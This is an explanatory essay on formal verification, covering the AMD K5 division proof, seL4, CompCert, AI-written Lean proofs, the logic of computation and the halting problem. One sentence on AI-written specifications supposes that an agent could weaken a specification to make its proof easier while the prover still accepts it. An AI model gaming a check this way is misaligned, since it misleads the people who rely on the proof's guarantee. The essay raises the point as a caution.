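The inputs are floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation. Each is a sign times a significand (a number at least 1 and less than 2) times a power of two. The K5's longest standard format keeps 64 bits of the significand. Most quotients don't fit. In binary, for example, 1/3 is 0.010101..., which never ends. The processor therefore has to round, and the IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic specifies how. Russinoff's *A Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance of the Floating Point Multiplication* quotes the standard's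 requirement that an operation behave "as if it first produced an intermediate result correct to infinite precision" and then rounded that result in the direction and to the precision the user has chosen.

To divide p by d, the microcode first approximates 1/d. It looks up the first 8 bits of d in a table of 128 entries, which gives an answer with a relative error below 3/512, or about 0.6%. It then applies two steps of the Newton-Raphson method, each of which replaces the approximation s with s(2 − sd). If s has relative error e, so that s = (1 − e)/d, the new value is

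```
s(2 − sd)  =  (1 − e)(1 + e)/d  =  (1 − e²)/d
```

Each step squares the error. In exact arithmetic, two steps would reduce an error of 3/512 to about one part in 850 million. The microcode also rounds intermediate results, and Moore and colleagues proved that the final error is still below 2⁻²⁸, or one part in 268 million.

The rest resembles long division. Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann (1996), in *A Mechanically Checked Proof of the Correctness of the Kernel*, illustrate it by dividing 430 by 12 in decimal. They take 0.083 as the approximation of 1/12, and each "quotient digit" has two significant figures:

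```
0.083 × 430      →  36           430 − 36 × 12            =  −2
0.083 × −2       →  −0.17        −2 + 0.17 × 12           =  0.04
0.083 × 0.04     →  0.0034       0.04 − 0.0034 × 12       =  −0.0008
0.083 × −0.0008  →  −0.000067    −0.0008 + 0.000067 × 12  =  0.000004
```

The first digit, 36, is slightly too big, so the remainder is negative and the next digit corrects it. The four digits add up to 35.833333.

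On the K5, each quotient digit has 24 bits. The remainders must be exact because the microcode computes every later digit from them, but the K5's multiplier is too small to multiply a 24-bit digit by a 64-bit divisor. The microcode therefore splits the divisor into two 32-bit halves, multiplies each by the digit, and subtracts the two products one after the other.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem covers every pair of floating-point numbers p and d in the 64-bit format, except where d is zero, and every rounding mode, which is a choice of direction and of precision up to 64 bits:

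```
divide(p, d, mode)  =  round(p/d, mode)
```

The left side is the microcode's result, and the right side is the exact quotient, rounded once. Moore and colleagues also proved that every intermediate result fits in the register that the microcode assigns to it.

Hoare's proof about division by repeated subtraction rested on an equation that stays true throughout the program, and so does this one. Once the microcode has found three digits and the remainder p₃, it is always the case that

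```
p  =  (q₀ + q₁ + q₂) × d  +  p₃
```

Dividing by d shows that the exact quotient is q₀ + q₁ + q₂ + p₃/d. The microcode approximates the last term with its fourth digit, q₃. The total rounds to the same answer with either q₃ or p₃/d, because they have the same sign and are both too small to reach the last bit of q₂. To establish this, the team had to prove that each non-zero digit is smaller than the one before it by a factor of roughly 2²³ or more.

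Adding up the digits creates another problem, because the microcode rounds after each addition, and rounding twice can give a different answer from rounding once. Suppose the exact value is 10.100001 in binary, just above two and a half. The processor should round this to 3, the nearest whole number. But if an earlier step has already rounded it to 10.10, it looks like an exact tie, and the usual rule rounds ties to the even number, 2.

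The K5 avoids this with "sticky" rounding, which cuts a number short but sets the last remaining bit to 1 if any of the dropped bits was 1. In the example, sticky rounding gives 10.11, which correctly rounds to 3. The proof needs a lemma about when sticky rounding can be applied to part of a sum without changing the sticky rounding of the whole. Moore and colleagues found this lemma "singularly difficult to prove".

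By contrast, the table of reciprocals was easy to verify. The team proved that any table passing a certain test is accurate enough, and ACL2 then ran the test on its 128 entries in about a hundredth of a second.

### What the designers already knew

Nobody had used ACL2 for floating-point arithmetic before, so the team had no library of lemmas to start from. *AMD5k86 Floating-Point Division* calls what they had to formalise first "floating-point folklore". In his foreword to Russinoff's *Formal Verification of Floating-Point Hardware Design* (2019), Moore recalls that AMD's engineers explained their algorithm with examples, graphs and assurances that a technique had worked in earlier products. His job was to turn this into formulas and prove them. When he presented a lemma about sticky rounding at a weekly meeting, everyone replied, "we knew that". He suspects that each of them could have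 stated some of the lemma's conditions, but that only he could have stated them all.

The project took nine weeks and about 1,200 lemmas, found no bugs, and did not delay the K5. ACL2 could recheck the whole proof in two hours, so Moore could see whether the theorem still held whenever someone corrected the hardware description.

The proof assumed that the K5's hardware adds, multiplies and rounds correctly. The rounding function appears on both sides of the equation, so the theorem could hold even if the team's model of the rounding hardware were wrong. The theorem did not cover infinities, signed zeros or the code for "not a number", which AMD tested exhaustively.

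### Later processors

AMD then hired David Russinoff, a number theorist at Computational Logic, to continue the work. He replaced the lemmas from the nine-week project, which Moore describes as valid but inelegant, with a systematic theory of floating-point arithmetic. He began with the K5's square root instruction. In *A Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance of the AMD K5*, Russinoff (1999) reports that his analysis led AMD to change the microcode to make sure the instruction was correct.

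Square roots don't fit easily into ACL2, whose numbers include fractions but not irrational numbers such as √2. Russinoff's solution was to state the theorem without mentioning the root. If w is the processor's answer for the square root of b, then for all non-negative fractions l and h:

```
if  l² ≤ b ≤ h²  then  round(l) ≤ w ≤ round(h)
```

One can choose l and h arbitrarily close to √b. If √b is irrational, both round to the same number as √b once they are close enough, so w must be that number.

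For a later AMD processor, the K7, Russinoff no longer assumed that the multiplier worked. He modelled the circuits for multiplication, division and square root as logical operations on bits, taking only whole-number addition and multiplication as given. This required some 3,000 further lemmas. His first attempts at a proof failed because the design had two flaws, which around 80 million tests had missed.

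Engineers at Centaur Technology, another processor company, used ACL2 to find a bug that was even harder to catch. Their floating-point adder gave a wrong answer for exactly one pair of numbers, which random testing would almost never have tried.

AMD continued to use the method for more than a decade. Russinoff (2000) verified a floating-point adder in *A Case Study in Formal Verification of Register-Transfer Logic with ACL2*, and later proofs covered dividers in the Llano and Steamroller processors. *Computation and Formal Verification of SRT* (2013), which covers Steamroller, also shows that similar results in a conventional published paper are "fatally flawed". A common alternative in industry is to compare a new circuit automatically with a trusted "golden model", but *Formal Verification of Floating-Point RTL with ACL2* points out that typically nobody has verified that model either.

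A proof at Oracle also made the hardware smaller. In *Formal Verification of Division and Square Root Implementations, an Oracle Report*, Rager, Ebergen and colleagues (2016) had to show that the error before the final rounding always stays within a certain bound. They expressed this error as a polynomial in the errors from the lookup table and from each multiplication, then calculated the range of values it could take. This calculation let them check whether the bound still held with smaller tables, and they halved the table for division and cut the one for square roots by 75%.

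None of these proofs covers a whole processor. In *Industrial Proofs with ACL2*, Kaufmann and Moore call them "little (but hard) theorems about big systems", and warn that a verified part can still fail if the rest of the chip sends it inputs the theorem excludes.

### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that shares out memory and processor time and passes messages between programs. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved in Isabelle that everything the kernel's C code can do is something that an abstract specification allows. The specification describes the effect of each request to the kernel but not how the kernel carries it out. One consequence is that the verified code never crashes, overruns a buffer or gets stuck in an endless loop.

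The kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and its proof had about 200,000 lines. Klein and colleagues put the total effort at around 20 person-years, of which 11 went into the proof and the rest into reusable tools and libraries. The proof took roughly two working hours per line of C, or four including the tools and libraries. Designing and writing the kernel had taken 2.2 person-years.

The proof exposed 144 defects in the C code, whereas earlier testing and use had exposed 16. The theorem assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly language were correct. In 2013 Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Klein removed the compiler assumption by checking the compiled machine code against the C. In 2018 researchers published Meltdown, an attack that reads protected memory by exploiting instructions that a processor runs ahead of time and then abandons. The hardware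 model left out this behaviour, and the developers had to add a defence for vulnerable Intel chips.

### The CompCert compiler

A compiler translates source code into machine code, and a faulty one can introduce bugs into a program already proved correct. Xavier Leroy's CompCert, described in *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (2009), is a C compiler with a proof in Rocq. The theorem is that if CompCert produces machine code without reporting an error, the machine code does only what the source program could have done. This assumes that the source program avoids operations that C leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. The compiler and its proof took about three person-years and came to 42,000 lines.

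Xuejun Yang and colleagues gave CompCert an unusually hard test in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers, and compared the results. They reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code for some valid program. CompCert's errors came from a part of the compiler that the proof didn't cover. Its model of the PowerPC processor also omitted the limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert sometimes produced instructions that the assembler rejected. After Leroy fixed the errors, the researchers found no more wrong code in about six years of processor time.

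### Bugs around the proof

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for such gaps in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. A distributed system runs on several computers that exchange messages, and it has to keep working when some of them fail.

The study found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the operating system, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. None were in the communication protocols, which the proofs covered and which are notoriously hard to get right. Because the study was a search for faults, it can't show how often verified systems fail compared with ordinary ones. But its results fit those for CompCert,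 where the bugs were outside the verified passes.

### Proofs written by AI

For decades the main objection to formal verification was its cost, which has since fallen steeply, most visibly in mathematics. In August 2026 dozens of agents running a model from Anthropic wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the proof has 13 million lines of Lean and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. One researcher supervised the agents and occasionally told them which part to tackle next. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had been leading a multi-year project with the same goal.

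The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the project. They succeeded after the researcher moved them to a platform that kept a graph of theorem statements separate from the proofs. An agent could then pick an unproved statement and rely on the others without reading their proofs. An ACL2 user similarly plans a proof as a series of lemmas, and here the agents did most of that planning too.

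The classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, was a larger task. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages by around 100 mathematicians. One part of it, the Feit-Thompson theorem, had taken 15 people six years to formalise by hand. Han (2026), in the Chinese-language *AI Writes Nearly a Million Lines of Code*, describes an AI system that formalised this theorem and three others in about seven months. In early September one of the system's developers said that the full classification was still very far off. Less than eight weeks later, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a complete proof in 43.1 million lines of Lean, which AI agents had written in 24 days under the direction of engineers and mathematicians.

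AI is also reducing the work needed for software proofs. Opus 4.6, for example, wrote a compiler proof in days rather than months. The 20 person-years spent on seL4 are therefore a poor guide to how much work a similar kernel proof would take now.

### What remains expensive

A proof is only as useful as the statement it proves. Anthropic used a program to confirm that the theorem its agents had proved matched the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean's standard mathematical library. That statement is short enough for anyone who knows some algebra to read. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is harder to check because it depends on definitions of families of groups and of 26 exceptional groups. If one of these definitions contains a mistake, a valid proof could prove the wrong theorem.

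Software usually needs even more definitions, including a description of the machine it runs on. Writing them was already a large part of the work when people wrote the proofs. In the 1990s Bishop Brock of Computational Logic spent 31 months on a Motorola signal processor. Writing the formal model took 15 of those months, partly because the design kept changing. Proving two of the processor's programs correct took a month each, and about half of the second month went into working out what the specification should be.

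AI can write both specifications and proofs, and a second AI can criticise them. But an agent that can change the specification can make its task easier by weakening it, and the prover would still accept the proof. Experts can miss such a weakness too, as they did in GPT-4's specification for common elements. As proofs become easier to produce, a growing share of the work is deciding what to prove, checking that the formal statement means the same thing, and testing the assumptions about everything outside the proof.

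An international committee had already defined most of what counts as correct floating-point arithmetic. AMD's engineers had no dispute with anyone about what p divided by d should be, and the sentence from IEEE 754 translates almost directly into the K5 theorem. But the full standard is an 80-page document in English. Rager and colleagues turned the parts they needed, including infinities and error flags, into an ACL2 specification, then ran it on millions of cases from Oracle's test suite to check that they had understood the standard correctly.

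Leroy also had a written standard to work from, although the C standard deliberately leaves some behaviour open and he had to choose how to formalise it. The seL4 team had no standard and wrote their own specification. They and their colleagues later proved that this specification has properties people want from a secure kernel, such as that a program can't change data without permission. This is good evidence for the specification, but it depends on agreement about what "secure" should mean. A hospital that wants to verify its robot's fairness has no written standard like IEEE 754 to work from.

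## Whether computation is proof in first-order logic

An ACL2 definition is both a program and an axiom, so running a program and reasoning about it involve the same equations. Some logicians and computer scientists go further and hold that a computation is a proof. It is a theorem that every computation that finishes has a matching first-order deduction from the program's rules to its result. The stronger claim that computation is nothing but deduction is disputed. Calling computation proof may also suggest that every truth about a program has a proof, which is false.

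### A machine's rules as axioms

A machine has two counters, each holding a whole number. At each step, if the second counter is above 0, the machine takes 1 from it and adds 1 to the first. Otherwise, it stops. The machine therefore adds the two numbers it starts with. If it starts with 1 and 2, for example, it stops with 3 in the first counter.

In logic, one can write s(x) for the number after x, so that s(0) is 1 and s(s(0)) is 2. Let Run(x, y) mean that at some point in the run the counters hold x and y, and let Halt(x) mean that the machine stops with x in the first counter. Three axioms then describe the machine and its input:

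```
start:  Run(s(0), s(s(0)))
move:   for all x and y,  if Run(x, s(y)) then Run(s(x), y)
stop:   for all x,        if Run(x, 0) then Halt(x)
```

The final state follows in four lines:

```
Run(s(0), s(s(0)))      start
Run(s(s(0)), s(0))      move, with x = s(0) and y = s(0)
Run(s(s(s(0))), 0)      move, with x = s(s(0)) and y = 0
Halt(s(s(s(0))))        stop, with x = s(s(s(0)))
```

Each line after the first takes two elementary inferences. One replaces the variables in a "for all" axiom with particular numbers, and the other derives Q from P and "if P then Q". The deduction passes through the same states as the machine, in the same order.

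This works for any machine with a finite list of exact instructions. Alan Turing did it in 1936 for what are now called Turing machines, which follow a finite table to read and write symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time. A tape needs more axioms than two counters because, when the machine changes one square, it must be possible to derive that every other square keeps its symbol. In Turing's first version, it was impossible to prove that certain squares were different from the one that had changed, so the contents of those squares couldn't be derived. He published a correction the next year that added axioms about the order of the squares.

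The three axioms for the counter machine are true of it and the logic is sound, so they can't prove the false claim that the machine stops with 4. But they also can't prove that it never stops with 4, because they would still be true if Run and Halt held for every number. Proving that it never does requires the further assumption that the machine reaches only the states its rules produce. This matters for verification because safety requirements usually state that something never happens. An ACL2 definition avoids the problem by giving each input exactly one value.

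### Turing's second argument

Turing also used logic to argue for the Church-Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can do anything a person can do by an effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) defines an effective method as a finite list of exact instructions that a person could carry out with paper and pencil, without insight or ingenuity, and that gives the result in finitely many steps. In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did such work for a living.

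Turing's best-known argument for the Church-Turing thesis analyses what a person does when computing by hand. The person can tell apart only finitely many symbols, sees only a few squares of paper at once, and has a limited number of relevant states of mind. Turing showed that a machine can imitate all of this.

His second argument begins with a different definition of a computable number. A number between 0 and 1, written in binary, counts as computable if, for every n, David Hilbert's first-order logic proves a statement that gives the nth digit. Turing showed that a machine can find every formula that this logic proves. A proof is a finite text that a machine can check, so the machine can go through all possible texts in order of length and pick out the proofs. To find the nth digit, it searches until it finds a proof of a statement that gives that digit. Conversely, if a Turing machine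 writes out the digits, one can derive each of them from axioms for the machine, as with the counters above. The two definitions therefore cover the same numbers.

Alonzo Church, who reached the thesis independently, had a similar argument with a gap in it. He allowed any logic whose rules were "effectively calculable". He then took this to mean that the rules were recursive, his own mathematical definition of "calculable". That comes close to assuming what he wanted to show, and the philosopher Wilfried Sieg calls it the "stumbling block" in Church's argument. Turing avoided it by choosing one logic and describing a machine that searches for proofs in it.

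### Kripke's argument from the completeness theorem

The philosopher and logician Saul Kripke developed this approach into an attempted proof of the thesis. Most logicians had agreed with Stephen Kleene, who wrote in 1952 that nobody could prove it, because "effectively calculable" is a vague, intuitive notion. In a paper of 2013 Kripke argued that it follows from a theorem of logic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, the argument has four steps:

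1. A computation is a deduction from its instructions.
2. First-order logic can express the steps of any mathematical argument. Kripke calls this Hilbert's thesis.
3. Whatever follows from first-order premises has a formal proof from them. This is Gödel's completeness theorem.
4. A Turing machine can find every formal proof.

It follows that a Turing machine can carry out every computation.

A two-line program illustrates the idea that a computation is a deduction. The first instruction puts 2 in a storage location r, and the second adds 3 to whatever is in r. If someone has carried out both instructions, it follows logically that r now holds 5.

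The completeness theorem, which Kurt Gödel proved in 1929, connects two meanings of "follows". An interpretation of some first-order sentences fixes which objects the variables range over and what the other symbols mean. A sentence follows from premises if it is true in every interpretation that makes all the premises true. There are usually infinitely many interpretations, so nobody could check them one by one. Gödel showed that whenever a sentence follows in this sense, a finite proof of it exists. (His incompleteness theorem of 1931 is about something else, namely whether one set of axioms can settle every question about numbers.)

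The completeness theorem adds nothing for the counter machine, because we already have the four-line proof. Kripke needs the theorem for computations that nobody has thought of yet. He assumes only that each step in them follows from what came before, and the theorem guarantees that a formal proof exists.

Kripke (2000), in *From the Church-Turing Thesis to the First-Order Algorithm Theorem*, was partly reacting to the attention that Turing's analysis of human computers had received. He doubted that this analysis could count as a proof by modern standards. The logician Robin Gandy had also worried that Turing's analysis didn't cover modern computers, which may do many things in parallel. Parallel steps are easy to express in logic. For a grid of cells that all change colour at once, a single axiom can state how the colour of every cell at time t + 1 depends on the colours of its neighbours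 at time t.

### Whether a computation is a deduction from its instructions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that one can describe following any instructions this way, not just those of a computation. If a cook puts a cake in the oven and then turns the oven on, it follows that the cake is in an oven that is on. The instructions could even be ones that a computer couldn't follow, such as "set r to 1 if this program ever stops, and to 0 if it never does", since no general method can determine whether a given program stops.

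This is a problem for anyone who thinks that computation is nothing but deduction, since it leaves no difference between computing and baking. It is less of a problem for Kripke's argument, which requires only that every computation be a deduction, not that every deduction be a computation. Kripke could also reply that the instruction about r doesn't entail a value for r by itself, because a person would also need to know whether the program stops to deduce one.

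In *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026) reconstruct Kripke's argument and treat computation as equal to deduction in generality. They note that his argument works whether or not computation is that general.

### Hilbert's thesis

The logician Jon Barwise introduced the name "Hilbert's thesis" in 1977 at the suggestion of Martin Davis, according to Kahle (2019) in *Is There a "Hilbert Thesis"?*. Hilbert did not propose the thesis himself. He did think that mathematicians could in principle formalise all their proofs, but in their 1928 textbook, he and Wilhelm Ackermann present first-order logic as a fragment of second-order logic, in which "all" and "some" can also range over properties, and argue that extending it to second-order logic is necessary.

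Kripke's next step depends on the choice of logic. Second-order logic, as usually understood, has no complete set of rules that a machine could use. If some computation involved a step that only second-order logic could express, the completeness theorem would not apply to that computation.

Barwise gives an example of what it takes to stay within first-order logic. On a 12-hour clock, adding any number of hours to itself often enough brings the hand back to 0. Algebraists study many systems with this property, in which every element x has a number n of at least 1 such that n copies of x add up to 0. A first-order theory whose variables range only over the system's elements can't express this, because n is an ordinary number and not an element. We can add the numbers and axioms for them, but the theory then contains all of first-order arithmetic, which Barwise remarked is hardly in the spirit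 of modern algebra. The statement "this program stops after some number of steps" has the same form.

Kahle nevertheless finds the evidence for Hilbert's thesis overwhelming, because several thousand years of mathematics have produced no counterexample. He also cites as support the computer-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. The Lean proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups are more recent evidence that mathematicians can formalise their arguments, though all three proofs used provers whose logic is richer than first-order logic. The thesis is also easier to defend if it allows each proof its own axioms, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem is an obstacle to putting all of mathematics into one fixed system, such as standard set theory.

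Kripke's version requires only that first-order logic can state the steps of an argument, and he notes that he could restrict it to the steps of computations. First-order logic can easily state steps like "take 1 from the second counter", so the restricted version is plainly true of existing programs. The uncertainty concerns kinds of computation that nobody has invented yet.

### Whether the argument is a proof

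Kripke's last two steps are theorems, but the first two connect an informal notion with a formal one. Turing analysed in detail what people do when they calculate. Kahle knows of no similar analysis of what people do when they prove things, and doesn't expect one. Ladha and colleagues conclude that the unprovable assumption in the Church-Turing thesis follows from another unprovable assumption, Hilbert's thesis.

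Turing thought that all arguments for his thesis were "fundamentally, appeals to intuition", including the one that Kripke built on. He later described the status of a closely related thesis as "something between a theorem and a definition". Kleene had a weaker reason for thinking Turing's thesis unprovable, which was that the notion of an effective method is vague. The logician Elliott Mendelson pointed out that everyone accepts a simple proof of the converse, that a person could compute by an effective method whatever a Turing machine can compute, just by following the machine's table. This proof also involves the notion of an effective method, so vagueness alone can't rule out a proof of the thesis.

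This question matters less for verification because engineers verify particular programs, written in languages with exact rules. They can write those rules as axioms and see that the program's steps follow from them, as with the counter machine, whether or not this works for every possible computation.

### Deduction with a strategy

A set of axioms usually allows many deductions, and a computer has to choose which to make. The computer scientist Pat Hayes therefore described computation as "controlled deduction". Kowalski credits him with the idea in *Algorithm = Logic + Control* (1979) and develops it by dividing an algorithm into logic, which is the knowledge it uses, and control, which is the strategy for using that knowledge.

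Kowalski wrote the logic as Horn clauses, which are rules with at most one conclusion and any number of conditions. The axioms for the counter machine are Horn clauses. So is this short program, adapted from one of his examples:

```
Father(Zeus, Ares)
Father(Ares, Harmonia)
Parent(x, y)       if  Father(x, y)
Parent(x, y)       if  Mother(x, y)
Grandparent(x, y)  if  Parent(x, z) and Parent(z, y)
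```

Suppose a user asks whether Zeus is a grandparent of Harmonia. The strategy Kowalski calls bottom-up starts from the facts. It derives that Zeus is a parent of Ares and that Ares is a parent of Harmonia, and then that Zeus is a grandparent of Harmonia. The top-down strategy starts from the question and looks for some z such that Zeus is a parent of z and z is a parent of Harmonia. It may try "Zeus is the mother of z", which fails, before it tries "Zeus is the father of z" and finds Ares. The user can also ask for every y such that Zeus is a grandparent of y, and the same clauses give the answer Harmonia.

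Kowalski shows that one definition can give several algorithms. His definition of the factorial function behaves like a loop when a computer uses it bottom-up and like a recursive function when the computer uses it top-down. Both algorithms give the same results, but their efficiency may differ.

A specification can serve as a program. One of Kowalski's clauses specifies that sorting x gives y if y is a permutation of x and y is in order. A computer could run it by trying permutations until it found an ordered one, but a list of ten different numbers has 3,628,800 permutations. Kowalski found no control strategy that made this clause into a reasonable sorting algorithm. But even a simple strategy is efficient with clauses that split the list into smaller and larger elements and sort each part.

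As a first approximation, Kowalski assumed that control affects only efficiency. In practice it can also determine whether an answer ever comes. He defines an ancestor with two clauses, one of which is:

```
Ancestor(x, y)  if  Ancestor(x, z) and Ancestor(z, y)
```

A top-down solver that always tries this clause first will start its search for someone whose ancestor is Zeus by looking for someone whose ancestor is Zeus, and will repeat this step forever. The answer follows from the clauses, and a better strategy would find it. A description of the program's logic alone would therefore leave out the fact that the program never finishes with this strategy.

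### Messages that arrive in any order

Carl Hewitt, who designed the programming language PLANNER, was a prominent critic of the view that computation is proof in first-order logic. Many people took his case for PLANNER as an argument against logic, though Kowalski thought it also supported the division into logic and control. Hewitt later raised a different objection, based on systems in which many programs exchange messages. The order in which messages arrive can affect the result, and nobody can deduce that order from the programs.

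Suppose a bank account holds £100 and refuses any withdrawal larger than its balance. One customer sends a deposit of £50, and at about the same time another sends a request to withdraw £120. If the deposit arrives first, the balance rises to £150 and then falls to £30. If the withdrawal request arrives first, the bank refuses it, and the balance ends at £150. The order of arrival depends on delays in the network, so neither result follows from the program and the two messages alone.

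Hewitt was right that such a run is not a deduction from the program alone. Kripke's first step, that a computation follows from its instructions, holds here only if the order of arrival counts as part of the input. The final balance follows once a record of that order is added as a premise.

One can also prove what holds under every order. In this example, the balance ends at either £30 or £150 and never falls below zero. For longer sequences of messages, one can prove that no deposit or withdrawal request turns a non-negative balance negative. By induction, the balance then never becomes negative, regardless of the number or order of messages. An ACL2 user can do the same by adding an input to the model that represents the order of arrival and proving the theorem for every value of that input. Engineers usually want this kind of guarantee because they can't control the network.

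### Bringsjord and Rapaport

Philosophers have also disagreed about whether computer science is a branch of logic. In 2018, Selmer Bringsjord criticised William Rapaport's definition of the field in the American Philosophical Association's newsletter *Philosophy and Computers*. Rapaport defined computer science as the study of what people can solve, accomplish or understand using a very small language. The language has two nouns, "0" and "1", three verbs, "move", "print" and "halt", and rules for sequencing instructions, choosing between them and repeating them.

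Bringsjord thought that this definition was biased towards procedures. He saw computation as part of reasoning, and computer science as a small part of logic. His main example is Prolog, a programming language based on Horn clauses, in which running a program means deducing a formula from a set of formulas. He also argued that someone who writes a procedure still has to show that it is correct, and can do so only by reasoning, so "Why not simply start and end with reasoning?"

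In *Comments on Bringsjord's "Logicist Remarks"*, Rapaport (2018) agrees that one can view computation as a part of reasoning, but not that it is "nothing more". He regards the logical and the procedural views as equivalent, like the different mathematical definitions of a computable function, and finds the procedural one clearer. He adds that Gödel found Turing's machines more convincing as an analysis of computation than his own recursive functions.

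The two views are equivalent in that they cover the same functions, but a function doesn't specify how the computer arrives at its answer. For example, the theorem that rev2 and rev give the same result doesn't show that rev is much slower. A logician can add this information, for instance by giving Run(x, y) a third number that counts the moves so far. Logic can therefore describe a procedure in as much detail as anyone wants. But the procedure is then something the axioms describe, which favours Rapaport's position that computation is more than reasoning.

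Bringsjord's argument from correctness is good advice for programmers, but it doesn't settle what computation is. Engineers also have to reason to show that a bridge will stand, but that doesn't make the bridge a piece of reasoning.

Bringsjord's logic also goes beyond first-order logic. He believes that computation extends beyond what Turing machines can do and includes discovering proofs in logics that allow infinitely long formulas and proofs. Even if he is right that all computation is reasoning, it would not follow that all computation is proof in first-order logic.

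### One run and every run

The four-line deduction about the counter machine covers only the input 1 and 2. A user would want to know that the machine adds correctly for every input. To state this, one can drop the start axiom and define addition in a way that suits the machine:

```
x + 0     =  x
x + s(y)  =  s(x) + y
```

The claim is then that for all x and y, if Run(x, y) then Halt(x + y).

When y is 0, this is the stop axiom. When y is 1, one use of the move axiom reduces the problem to the case where y is 0. When y is 2, it takes two uses, and so on. Every value of y has its own proof, each one move longer than the one before, but no proof of this kind covers all values at once.

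Induction proves the claim for every number. Assume the claim holds for some y and every x, and suppose Run(x, s(y)). The move axiom gives Run(s(x), y). By the assumption, the machine then stops with s(x) + y in the first counter, which by definition is x + s(y). The claim therefore holds for s(y) as well, and so for every number. In ACL2, this step comes from the induction rule, which the termination proof justifies.

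A hospital robot's program and a log of one day's sensor readings may be enough to deduce everything the program told the robot to do that day. To prove that the program never sends the robot into an occupied operating theatre, an engineer has to find a condition that holds at the start and remains true after every possible step. Proofs about programs with loops generally work this way. Hoare's proof about division, for example, used an equation that every pass through the loop preserves.

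Without induction, the claim about the counter machine doesn't follow from the axioms at all. To see why, imagine an interpretation in which the "numbers" include 0, 1, 2 and so on, but also an extra chain that has no beginning and no end:

```
0, 1, 2, 3, ...          ..., c − 2, c − 1, c, c + 1, c + 2, ...
```

If the second counter starts at c, it counts down through c − 1, c − 2 and so on without ever reaching 0, so the machine never stops. The move axiom, the stop axiom and the definition of addition can all be true in this interpretation, while the claim that the machine always stops with the sum is false. A sound logic therefore can't prove the claim from those axioms alone.

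Adding induction axioms rules out this particular interpretation, but no set of first-order axioms can exclude all extra numbers. Given any first-order axioms that are true of the ordinary numbers, we can add a new name, c, and an endless list of further axioms: c is greater than 0, c is greater than 1, c is greater than 2, and so on. A proof of a contradiction would be finite, so it could use only finitely many of these. But any finite number of them are true if c is a large enough ordinary number, so there can be no such proof. By the completeness theorem, axioms that lead to no contradiction are all true in some interpretation. In that interpretation, c is greater than every ordinary number, which makes it what logicians call a non-standard number.

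Non-standard numbers can't make a proved theorem wrong. A theorem is true in every interpretation of the axioms, including the one that contains only the ordinary numbers, which are the ones that count steps in a real run. However, some statements that are true of the ordinary numbers can't be proved, because they are false in some interpretation with extra numbers. For example, a program may run forever while some interpretation contains a non-standard number n for which "the program has stopped after n steps" is true. The axioms then don't imply that the program never stops. Second-order logic can exclude the extra numbers by applying induction to every property, including those that no formula expresses, but unlike first-order logic, it has no complete set of proof rules.

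If a program stops on a given input, the run itself provides a proof that it does. If it runs forever, there may be a proof of that too, perhaps by induction, but by Gödel's incompleteness theorem any fixed set of suitable axioms will leave some true cases unprovable.

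## What no general method can decide

David Hilbert hoped for a mechanical method that would decide whether any given formula of first-order logic is provable. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no such method exists. For the same reason, no general method can answer many questions about what programs do, including moral ones. These results limit what a single method can do for all programs, but writers on AI often draw the stronger conclusion that nobody can prove a powerful system safe.

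### The decision problem

A yes-or-no question is decidable if one procedure gives the right answer in every case after finitely many steps. In 1928 Hilbert and Ackermann called finding such a procedure for first-order logic the main problem of mathematical logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hilbert already knew that two parts of the logic were decidable. One is the logic of "and", "or" and "not", where a truth table settles every formula. The other allows "all" and "some" but only with predicates that apply to one thing at a time, such as "x is red", not relations such as "x is taller than y".

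For the whole logic, Turing's search through all possible proofs finds a proof if one exists. Otherwise the search never ends, and stopping it at any point would not establish that there is no proof.

No general procedure can decide whether a given formula is provable, because it would also decide whether any given machine stops, which no procedure can do. The axioms for the counter machine prove "there is an x such that Halt(x)" exactly when the machine stops, and one can write similar axioms for every Turing machine. Hilbert and Ackermann had written that they expected a computational treatment of logical formulas to be possible, but they cut the sentence from their 1938 edition.

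### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops on that input. Suppose a program called halts always gave the right answer. Since a program is a text, it can be an input to another program, or even to itself. One could then write:

```
contrary(p)  =  loop forever    if halts(p, p) answers "yes"
                stop            if halts(p, p) answers "no"
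```

When contrary runs on its own text, it loops forever if halts predicts that it will stop, and stops if halts predicts that it will loop forever. The prediction is wrong either way, so halts cannot exist.

If a program stops, running it for long enough will confirm that it does. No procedure can confirm every case in which a program never stops, because running that procedure alongside the program and waiting for either to finish would solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do.

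ACL2's termination check has a similar limit. One could list all the functions from numbers to numbers that ACL2 can prove terminate, as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, by going through all possible proofs. Let g(n) be fₙ(n) + 1. If ACL2 is sound, g always terminates, but it differs from every function on the list, so ACL2 can't prove that it terminates. A new axiom or technique may let ACL2 prove that g terminates, but the same construction then gives another function for which it can't.

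### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved a much more general result, known as Rice's theorem. It covers any property that some programs have and others don't, and that depends only on which answers a program gives to which inputs. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

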